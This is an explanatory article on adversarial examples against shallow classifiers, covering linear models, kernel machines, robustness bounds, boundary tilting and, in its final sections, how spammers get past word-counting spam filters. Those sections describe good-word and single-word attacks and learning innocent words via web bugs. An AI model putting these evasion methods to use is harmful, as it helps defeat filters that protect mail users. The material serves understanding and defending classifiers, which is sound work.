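# Are shallow text and image classifiers as easy to fool as deep networks?

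## What is a shallow classifier, and what counts as an attack on it?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists sorting mail, recognising faces and grading homework among the examples. Most modern classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, and an attacker can often mislead them. The attacker takes an email or a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes it slightly, so that the classifier gives it a different label but people would not. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example.

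Models simpler than deep neural networks are clearly vulnerable to adversarial examples to some degree, although most research since 2014 has dealt with deep networks and the weakness is often treated as peculiar to them. Researchers had published attacks on linear spam filters ten years earlier, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls the 2014 starting date the field's main misconception. It is harder to determine whether simpler models are equally vulnerable, and what a successful attack reveals about how a classifier represents its inputs.

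### Fixed features and learned features

A classifier works on features, which are numbers that describe the input. For decades, engineers designed the features by hand, and the classifier learned only the final decision rule (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, *Nature*, 2015). A deep network learns the features too. It passes the input through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer below. In an image network, the lowest layer typically responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and higher ones to parts of objects.

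A shallow classifier applies one learned decision rule to the raw input or to features fixed in advance. This definition is slightly blurry because some "fixed" features come from an earlier statistical step, but it clearly excludes a support vector machine that runs on the output of a deep network. Biggio and Roli describe an attack on such a hybrid in the vision system of the iCub robot, and they trace the weakness to the deep network.

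LeCun and colleagues use the example of two dogs and a wolf to explain why features matter. Photographs of two Samoyeds, a white, wolf-like breed, can differ in almost every pixel if the poses and backgrounds differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background can have nearly identical pixels. A shallow classifier on raw pixels therefore cannot group the two dogs together and separate them from the wolf. It needs features that respond to the difference between dog and wolf and ignore the pose.

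Six shallow classifiers appear repeatedly in research on attacks. In the table, x is the list of features and xⱼ is one of them. The classifier picks the label with the highest score. When there are only two classes and one score, it uses the score's sign to pick the label.

| Classifier | Scoring rule | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | log P(class) + Σⱼ xⱼ log P(word j given class) | The program counts how common each word is in each class |
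| Logistic regression | w·x + b for each class, converted into probabilities | The weights w make the correct training labels as probable as possible |
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | w·x + b | The weights leave a wide margin between the classes |
| Kernel machine | Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), summed over the training examples xᵢ | Each training example receives a weight αᵢ |
| Nearest neighbours | The commonest label among the k training examples closest to x | The program stores the examples |
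| Tree ensemble | Σₜ hₜ(x), where tree t sends x through yes-or-no tests to a leaf with a score | The program chooses the tests and the leaf scores |

Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the linear SVM all score an input by adding up its weighted features, and differ only in how they choose the weights. A kernel machine instead uses a kernel function K, which measures how similar two inputs are. The common Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²), equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale σ. With this kernel, the score is a nonlinear function of the input.

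### From words and patches to a score

Texts and images often reach a shallow classifier as a bag, meaning a list of counts without order or position.

To classify a text, a program first splits it into tokens, which are roughly words, and counts how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs. It usually reweights the counts by TF-IDF, which multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 emails, using base-10 logarithms, a word that occurs in 10 emails gets a factor of 2, a word in 500 gets about 0.3, and a word in all of them gets 0, so it drops out. A linear classifier then uses these values to assign the text to a class. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) describes a version in which each word has a separate weight for each class, and the classifier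 picks the class with the highest weighted total.

A photograph has no words to count, so the designers of image classifiers had to manufacture some. The program begins by describing small patches of the image with a local descriptor. One popular descriptor is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. It lays a grid of four by four cells over the surroundings of a distinctive point and records, for each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which makes 128 numbers. The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, keeps a similar record of edge directions for a regular grid of cells. A clustering algorithm then sorts the descriptors from the training images into groups of look-alike patches, perhaps a thousand of them, and the centre of each group becomes a "visual word". For a new image the program replaces every patch with the nearest visual word, counts the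 words, and passes the resulting histogram to a classifier, often an SVM. (HOG features also go to a linear SVM directly, without any counting, and in that case the position of each cell survives.)

Brendel and Bethge (2019) describe this parallel between words and visual words in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. They add that these models were the most successful at large-scale object recognition before deep learning. The best of them had the right label among their top five guesses up to 75% of the time on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs.

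In a classifier with a linear rule, each word or patch contributes the same amount to the score regardless of what surrounds it. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would therefore carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. This independence helps an attacker, who can add up the effects of separate changes.

Visual words also make the attack harder. Replacing a patch with its nearest visual word is a form of rounding, so a slight change to the pixels may leave the histogram unchanged, or may switch the patch to another word, lowering one count by one and raising another by one. Because the attacker edits pixels, knowing which histogram would mislead the SVM is of little use without an image that produces it.

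### The attacker's knowledge and budget

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks tamper with training. Adversarial examples come from evasion attacks, which change the input at test time without changing the trained classifier.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's internals but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker has zero knowledge, since anyone targeting an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data were pictures of animals. That knowledge is often enough to train a substitute model, called a surrogate. An attack computed on the surrogate and then tried on the real target is called a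 transfer attack. White-box attacks are the least realistic but the most informative, because they come closest to the worst case.

The attacker also works within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here y is the correct label, f(x + δ) is the classifier's scores, and the loss grows as those scores move away from y. The bars denote a norm, a rule for measuring size, and the choice of norm determines which changes are allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm (strictly speaking not a norm) is the number of pixels changed.

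Suppose an image has 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 8/255, a barely visible change, has a size of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.88 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning one black pixel white has a size of 1 in all three norms. The single-pixel change is therefore much larger than the uniform shift in ℓ∞ but much smaller in ℓ0, so a claim that a model withstands "small" changes is meaningful only if the norm is specified.

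Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, x + ε · sign(gradient), which moves every pixel by the full budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. One step is enough for a linear score with two classes, because its slopes are the same everywhere. Trees and nearest neighbours have no useful slopes, because their output jumps from one value to another. Biggio and Roli note that attackers of decision trees either use more elaborate search methods or attack a smooth surrogate.

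### What the measurements mean

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, define it as 1 minus the probability that some δ within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, and the true figure may be lower. When robust accuracy is plotted against ε, the curves for two models can cross, so the model that is more accurate at ε = 0 may be less accurate under heavy attack.

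The minimal perturbation is the smallest change to a given input that makes the classifier mislabel it. Yadav and colleagues estimate it by bisection, raising the budget when an attack fails and lowering it when one succeeds. Biggio and Roli accept it as a measure of sensitivity but think it is a poor guide to security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. A real attacker would use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, which also helps the attack transfer to other models.

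A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. If the loss is flat or jagged around an input, PGD stalls or moves in the wrong direction, and the classifier looks robust even though adversarial examples lie close by. This is called gradient masking, and many supposed defences turned out to rely on it. NIST describes a 2018 attack that defeated several of them by replacing the useless gradient with an approximate one.

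Yadav and colleagues check for masking with an attack that needs no access to the gradient. It shifts every pixel up or down at random, compares the resulting loss with the loss after the opposite shift, and estimates the slope from the difference. This attack uses less information than PGD, so it should do worse. It did considerably better on one family of models, random-feature approximations to a kernel machine with the Laplacian kernel, which means that the high robust accuracy under PGD overstated how robust those models were.

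### Why words need a different measure

All of this assumes that a change can be as small as the attacker likes. NIST lists the discreteness of text and the need to preserve meaning among the main difficulties in attacking language models and text classifiers. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change the word "free" by 1%. One could measure distance between TF-IDF lists instead, but most points near a given list correspond to no document, because a word can only appear a whole number of times.

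Researchers therefore count edits, such as words replaced or inserted, or characters altered, often as a share of the text's length. This count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse a review, while adding fifty harmless words to the end of a spam email leaves the sales pitch intact. Attacks on text usually have to meet another condition besides the edit budget, such as that human readers still assign the original label. Results are hard to compare when these conditions differ, and edit counts should never be compared directly with pixel budgets, which are on a different scale.

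### Too sensitive and too invariant

So far, a mistake has meant that the label changes when it should not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that deep networks also make the opposite mistake, keeping the same label when it should change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both mistakes by human judgement. Their definitions compare an input x that the classifier labels correctly with a changed version x* within the budget. An oversensitivity error occurs when the classifier's label changes although people would label x and x* alike. An excessive-invariance error occurs when the classifier's label stays the same although people would give x* a different one.

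A spam filter that lets an email through once the sender writes "l0ttery" for "lottery" commits an oversensitivity error. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate excessive invariance with a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, but that overly invariant models still classify as a 3. Bags of words have a version of this fault built in. The textbook page *Term frequency and weighting* gives the example of "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which have identical word counts, so no classifier that uses only those counts can tell them apart.

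The standard budgets cover only oversensitivity, and they rest on the assumption that no change within ε alters the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same ℓ2 size as adding random noise that leaves the bird in place. They also prove that the problem has no easy fix. If a distance measure always ranked same-label images as closer than differently labelled ones, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would make no errors, so the measure would already solve the classification task.

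A generous limit on changes can therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Tramèr and colleagues took a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy against any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered digits within that limit to make people read a different digit. On the successful alterations, the model agreed with people 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when a person had. The guarantee held throughout, but it protected the original label, which was wrong once people read a different digit.

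### What a fair comparison requires

The two models need the same training set, the same test inputs, and the same budget, measured on the raw input before any feature extraction. The images must also be the same size, because a given ℓ2 budget is looser for a small image than for a large one.

Each model must also face an equally capable attacker, which may require a different attack for each. Biggio and Roli give an example of how a poorly matched attack can make a model look secure. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and found that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They suspected that the nonlinear kernel was protecting the detector, but their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and others evaded such models without much trouble by following the gradient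 of the kernel machine itself, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Tests today can be biased in the same direction, because researchers have used neural networks to refine the standard attacks. Yadav and colleagues concede that their attacks may therefore make kernel machines look more robust than they are. They think this is unlikely, because the loss of a kernel machine should be smooth and easy to maximize, and because they found no gradient masking in the kernel machines proper when they used a gradient-free attack.

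A comparison needs to report both clean accuracy, the accuracy without any attack, and robust accuracy. If one model falls from 95% to 60% and another from 75% to 60%, their robust accuracy is equal, but the first has lost 35 points and the second 15. The loss alone isn't enough either, because a classifier that gives every input the same label loses nothing under any attack and is useless.

One way to keep differences in clean accuracy from affecting a comparison is to use only inputs that every model labels correctly. Yadav and colleagues do this with 388 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and for each image they divide one model's minimal perturbation by another's. Images that every model labels correctly are probably the easier ones, so the comparison leaves out harder images.

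## Why can a linear classifier be fooled by many tiny changes?

The contributions to a linear score add up, so the most an attacker can gain from many small changes is easy to calculate. Let the score be s = w·x + b, and suppose the attacker can change each input value xⱼ by an amount δⱼ between −ε and ε. The score then changes by w·δ = Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ. Each term is at most ε|wⱼ|, so the sum is at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches this maximum with δ = ε·sign(w), which raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Reversing the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

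The attacker can therefore move an input to the decision boundary exactly when ε‖w‖₁ is at least |s|, so the minimal perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm is |s|/‖w‖₁. In the Euclidean norm, the shortest path to the boundary runs along w, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and has length |s|/‖w‖₂. Multiplying w and b by ten also multiplies the score s by ten and leaves both distances unchanged, so large weights alone don't make a classifier fragile.

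The same algebra shows why a single FGSM step is enough for a linear model with two classes. With labels y = ±1, logistic regression has the loss log(1 + exp(−y·s)), whose gradient with respect to the input is always a positive multiple of −y·w. The gradient's sign pattern is therefore the same for every input with the same label, so one step of size ε reaches the highest loss possible within the budget. With three or more classes, the gradient mixes the weights of all the classes, and a single step may miss the best attack. An exact attack would try each wrong class in turn, stepping along the sign of that class's weights minus the correct class's weights.

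### An example with 3,000 pixels

Suppose a classifier takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has about 3,000 pixel values, and its weights all have size 0.02, some positive and some negative. If ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value by ε moves the score by 0.02 × 0.031, or about 0.0006. If all 3,000 changes move the score in the same direction, it moves by 1.88. In a logistic regression, that is enough to lower a score of 1 to −0.88, which reduces the probability of the positive class from 73% to 29%.

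If a coin flip instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel. The average change in the score is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0006 × √3,000, or about 0.034. The aligned change is √3,000, or about 55, times as large as this standard deviation. Random noise would have to land 29 standard deviations from its average to bring the score from 1 down to zero, so a classifier can handle grainy photographs well and still fail against an attacker who changes each pixel by no more than the grain does.

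### The early experiments

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to let tiny changes fool a classifier. Researchers who noticed in 2013 that such changes fool deep networks had suspected the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so the paper reasoned that changes smaller than that shouldn't affect a classifier's output. But thousands of them can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's output if they line up with its weights.

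"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25, meaning that each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. On all ten digits with the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier, which is logistic regression for several classes, had an error rate of 99.9% and an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. A deep "maxout" network had a lower error rate, 89.4%, but a higher average confidence in its wrong answers, 97.6%.

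The softmax classifier's extra ten points of error don't show that it was easier to fool. FGSM follows a straight-line approximation of the deep network's loss, so a stronger attack might have caused the network to make more errors. The perturbation budget was also large, about eight times the 8/255 in the example above. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was reasonable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits.

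Karpathy (2015) repeated the exercise on photographs in a blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier with 12.3 million weights to sort them into 1,000 classes. To make it classify a picture as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the picture. This worked on photographs and on random noise, often without a visible change. However, his best classifier was only 3% accurate (chance is 0.1%), and he conceded that fooling it was less impressive than fooling a state-of-the-art network. The post shows that the attack can work, but doesn't report success rates or limits on the size of the changes.

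His smallest example has an input of ten values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. The score is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 5%. Moving each value by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 5, to 2, and the probability to 88%.

### How far from the boundary can the data be?

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives a limit on robustness that holds for every linear classifier, however it is trained. Experiments on particular classifiers can't establish such a limit, because better training might still produce a robust one. The paper measures robustness as the average Euclidean distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary.

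Suppose that two classes are equally common and that a linear classifier makes no errors. The distance of each input from the boundary is then its score divided by ‖w‖₂, with the sign flipped for the negative class. Averaging these distances gives half the gap between the two class means, measured along the direction of w. A gap measured along one direction can't exceed the full distance between the means, so

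average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the two classes. Errors loosen the limit. If the boundary passes through the origin, the extra allowance is 2MR, where R is the error rate and M is the greatest length of any input. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the means the distinguishability of the classes. In photographs it's often small, because objects appear in so many positions and poses that the average images of two classes look much alike. An accurate linear classifier for such a task must then be easy to fool.

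One example uses images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel of a vertical-line image is also brighter by a small amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the brightness, but an attacker only has to cancel this small brightness shift. With d pixels, the distance to the boundary is a√d, which approaches zero as a does, and no error-free linear classifier can do better. A quadratic classifier can multiply pairs of pixels. For two-by-two images, it can detect the line's direction by adding the products within each column and subtracting the products within each row. Its distance to the boundary is about 0.71 however small a is.

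For quadratic classifiers, the corresponding limit depends on how the classes differ in their second moments, the average products of pairs of pixels. These can differ a great deal even when the average images are nearly the same. Fawzi and colleagues then tested several SVMs on two tasks, telling handwritten 4s from 5s and photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of cars, with every image scaled to length 1.

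| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: average distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic SVM | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The more flexible classifiers were more accurate on both datasets. They were also harder to fool on the digits, but hardly more so on the photographs. The quadratic limit for the photographs was 0.87, nearly thirty times what the quadratic SVM achieved, so in practice only the linear limit is informative. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task, which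 fits the digits better than the photographs. The distances for the nonlinear models may also be too high, since the search can miss the smallest change.

They also prove that the gap between aligned and random changes in the 3,000-pixel example applies to linear classifiers in general. A linear classifier withstands random noise longer than the minimal perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. The linear SVM for digits gave the same label after about 99% of random changes of length 0.97, nearly as long as the image, while a chosen change of length 0.08 was enough to flip the label.

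### Is a large number of pixels enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept the algebra but reject Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion from it. The change that the attack makes to the score grows with the number of pixels, but so can the ordinary score w·x. If both grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant and extra pixels give the attacker no advantage.

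Tanay and Griffin tested whether larger images are easier to attack by enlarging the MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, adding a little noise, and training a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the large images were no easier to attack despite having 51 times as many pixels.

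This refutes the idea that pixel count alone matters, but it doesn't apply to every kind of added feature. In an enlarged image, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so their contributions to the score mostly agree and the score grows as fast as the attack's effect. If the extra features' contributions largely cancel, the ordinary score grows only with the square root of their number, and each one helps the attacker.

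Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class puts almost no weight on the left half and nearly equal weights on the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey. Going equally far beyond the boundary turns a black half white, which produces a genuine member of the other class rather than an adversarial example. The sum of the absolute weights is large, but so are the scores, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is half the brightness range on every pixel in the right half.

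Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that a linear classifier that needs a visible, meaningful change to be fooled does little to explain why an invisible, noise-like change fools a deep network. The changes that fooled logistic regression on MNIST are plainly visible, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, with changes too small to see (ε = 0.007). Goodfellow and colleagues thought the pattern of the logistic regression's weights had no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin found that it closely resembles the average 3 minus the average 7.

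### Tilted boundaries

The alternative explanation starts from the fact that natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the two classes correctly within that part and still pass just outside it, very close to the images.

Suppose a linear classifier has two features. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second stays within 0.001 of zero for both. If the classifier uses only the first feature, with a weight of 1, its boundary is at a distance of 1 from the data. Adding the second feature with a weight of 100 changes the score by at most 0.1 on real data, which doesn't change any predicted label, so test accuracy is still perfect. But the boundary is now almost parallel to the line joining the two classes, and its distance from the data has fallen to about 0.01. An attacker can cross it with a small change to the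 second feature, which barely varies in real data.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle θ between the classifier's weights and the line that joins the two class means. A classifier with no tilt assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. In a follow-up article, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for classes of equal size the average distance to the boundary is

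½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ cos θ,

with misclassified inputs counting as negative distances. This is the limit of Fawzi and colleagues multiplied by cos θ, so an error-free classifier reaches the limit only when it has no tilt. Tilting can be almost free in terms of accuracy. In one calculation from the 2016 paper, a direction has a millionth of the variance of the rest of the data. Tilting the boundary along it from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of just 0.2% of inputs, although the average distance to the boundary falls to less than a sixth of its former value.

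### Why training tilts the boundary, and what regularisation does

A learning algorithm may tilt the boundary if doing so corrects a few training examples that are hard to fit. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, which made the best achievable error rate 2.5%. When an SVM was allowed to misclassify some training images, its boundary tilted by only 3% of a right angle and it remained robust. When an SVM had to fit every training image, its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle, which brought the training error to zero. An attacker could then fool this linear classifier with faint, high-frequency patterns that look like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

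L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss, controls this trade-off. Shrinking all the weights and b equally leaves the boundary where it is, so smaller weights don't in themselves force the attacker to make larger changes, contrary to Karpathy's intuition. Tanay and Griffin explain in the 2018 article how the penalty changes the direction of the weights. An SVM's loss is zero for an example that it classifies correctly with a score of at least 1, and rises linearly as the score falls below 1. If the penalty keeps the weights very small, all the scores are below 1, every example counts equally, and training maximises the average distance to the boundary. If the weights can grow, nearly all the correct examples score above 1 and add nothing to the loss. Training then concentrates on the remaining errors and tilts the boundary to fix them.

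When the classifier was trained to separate 3s from 7s, the tilt ranged from 5% of a right angle under the strongest regularisation to 92% under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt. Up to that point, tilting made the classifier more accurate but also easier to fool. Beyond it, the classifier was overfitting, and further tilting made it less accurate on new digits and even easier to fool. The 2018 article repeats the experiment for every pair of digits. The strongest tilts occur for pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7 and 9, and not for easy ones such as 0 and 1.

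Karpathy had seen a similar pattern on ImageNet. With strong regularisation, his classifier had smooth weights and an accuracy of 1.6%, and he could fool it only with noticeable changes. With very weak regularisation, the accuracy was 2.8%, and images that looked untouched produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. His most accurate classifier, at 3.0%, also had noisy weights, so the best setting for accuracy wasn't the best for robustness.

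The remedy also depends on how the features are scaled. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs after two common preprocessing steps that stretch directions of low variance, and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Test error fell to 1.2% when they rescaled each pixel and to 1.5% when they used PCA whitening, which gives every independent direction in the data the same variance. However, the boundary tilted by 95% of a right angle with rescaling and by almost 100% with whitening, where a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could flip a label. The penalty limits the weights on the rescaled features, but a small weight there can correspond to an enormous one on the original pixels.

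### What survives of the linear explanation

The formula ε‖w‖₁ is correct, and it shows that many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues were also right that adversarial examples require neither depth nor nonlinearity. But the stronger claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient doesn't hold, because the scores must also be small compared with the sum of the absolute weights. Whether they are depends on the data and the training.

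The tilting account is less well supported for deep networks. A deep network's boundary is curved, so no single angle describes it. Tanay and Griffin hypothesized in 2016 that the account extends to deep networks, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that training a deep network on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

More recent theory combines the two accounts for linear classifiers. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) assume that a true linear rule with weights w* determines the labels and that a classifier has learned somewhat different weights ŵ. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's label without changing the true score w*·x. This excludes cases like the half-black image, where the attacker succeeds only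 by changing what the image is.

A consistent attack can use only the part of ŵ perpendicular to w*. In the Euclidean norm, and with b = 0, such an attack exists exactly when ε times the length of that part is at least |ŵ·x|. If the classifier has learned the true rule perfectly, the perpendicular part is zero and no consistent attack exists in any number of dimensions. If the learned weights are off by a fixed angle in a random direction, then for random Gaussian inputs and a fixed budget, the probability that an attack exists approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. In one example, flipping half the labels takes a change of about 1/√d when a typical input has length 1. At 3,000 dimensions, that would be roughly 2% of the input's length.

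Vilucchio and colleagues also find that, for the same amount of error in the weights, a classifier is more vulnerable when the error lies in directions of low variance, as the tilting account predicts. More training data reduces the error, but under their assumptions no finite amount removes it when the true weights can take any value. These results are for Gaussian inputs and a task that a linear rule can solve, and photographs satisfy neither condition.

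## How do attackers get past filters that count words?

A spam filter that counts words adds up weights just as a linear image classifier does, and spammers learned early to exploit this. In *So Far, So Good* (August 2003), Paul Graham reported that for a couple of months he had been receiving spam written specifically to get past Bayesian filters, which work like naive Bayes. His essay from a year earlier had helped make such filters popular. By 2004 researchers were measuring how well the attacks worked.

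### The arithmetic of a good-word attack

With only two classes, the naive Bayes scores reduce to a single number, which in its simplest form is

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word given spam) / P(word given legitimate)],

where the sum runs over the words in the email. Each word therefore has a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. In a good-word attack, whether on naive Bayes or on logistic regression, the spammer leaves the sales pitch alone and adds words with negative weights until the total falls below the filter's threshold.

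Suppose a filter scores each email by the natural logarithm of the odds that it is spam, and blocks anything above zero. A spam email whose words add up to +5.5 has odds of about 245 to 1, or a 99.6% probability of being spam. The spammer leaves the original text unchanged and adds words that each have a weight of −0.9, meaning they are about two and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Six of these words lower the score to 0.1, and the filter still blocks the email. A seventh lowers it to −0.8, a 31% probability of spam, and the email reaches the inbox.

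A spammer can add the fewest words by starting with the word that has the most negative weight, then adding the next most negative, until the total crosses the threshold.

Attackers can get past a filter that counts repeats by adding a single word many times. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) demonstrated this in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*. POPFile is an open-source naive Bayes filter that Graham-Cumming wrote. They took a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile rated 99.98% likely to be spam and added the word "one" a thousand times. The word was almost neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam, so each copy lowered the log-odds of spam by 0.14. The advertisement started at 8.7, so 61 copies would have made POPFile rate it as more likely legitimate than spam. A thousand copies reduced the probability of spam to about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

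In the filters of long-time POPFile users, between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common English words counted as evidence of legitimate mail, so a spammer who picked one at random would usually succeed. However, the trick depends on how the filter counts words. Filters such as SpamBayes register only whether a word appears, and POPFile could have capped the count or ignored words that were nearly neutral.

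### Guessing the innocent words

In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Paul Graham argued that adding words to a spam email would rarely get it past his filter. The filter scored only the fifteen most telling words in an email, so no number of neutral words like "onion" could outweigh "viagra". The words that could outweigh it, such as friends' nicknames and terms from the recipient's work, differ from person to person, and spammers can't know them.

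He also describes being emailed his own article on spam filtering. The article is full of spam vocabulary, but it also contained words, including "spammers", that were common in his real mail and absent from his spam. These words displaced the spam words from the top fifteen, so the email received the lowest possible spam score. A spammer who knew his vocabulary could have done the same on purpose.

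The first tests supported Graham about random words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (John Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an experiment he presented in 2004. He added random words to a short spam email, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got past POPFile. But also in 2004, Greg Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones, although neither method worked on another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that Wittel and Wu's test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily.

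Graham's argument about personal vocabulary fails when many people share one filter. Lowd and Meek (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, 2005) trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers labelled, and used each filter for all recipients. They estimated how many words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They call an attack passive if the spammer chooses the words without feedback from the filter.

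Adding random dictionary words to spam made it easier to catch, because spammers were already padding their emails with them. Adding words that are frequent in news, books, speech or online discussions helped spam get past the filters, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best passive method picked words that are common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam. With the most suitable collection of English text, this method needed 112 words to get past naive Bayes and 149 to get past logistic regression.

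A filter that uses few features can be much more fragile. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested a version of naive Bayes on Spambase, a public dataset, and let the attacker add one good word to each spam email. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. That share varied widely over 100 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. One word probably had such a large effect because Spambase describes an email by a few dozen words and characters, while Lowd and Meek's filters used nearly 290,000 features.

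### Learning the words from the filter

A spammer who can see which emails get through can learn which words beat the filter. In his other 2004 experiment, Graham-Cumming added random words to spam and included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the email. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the results. After 10,000 emails to one user, he had a short list of words that would get spam through. The attack was impractical, and users could stop it by turning off remote images.

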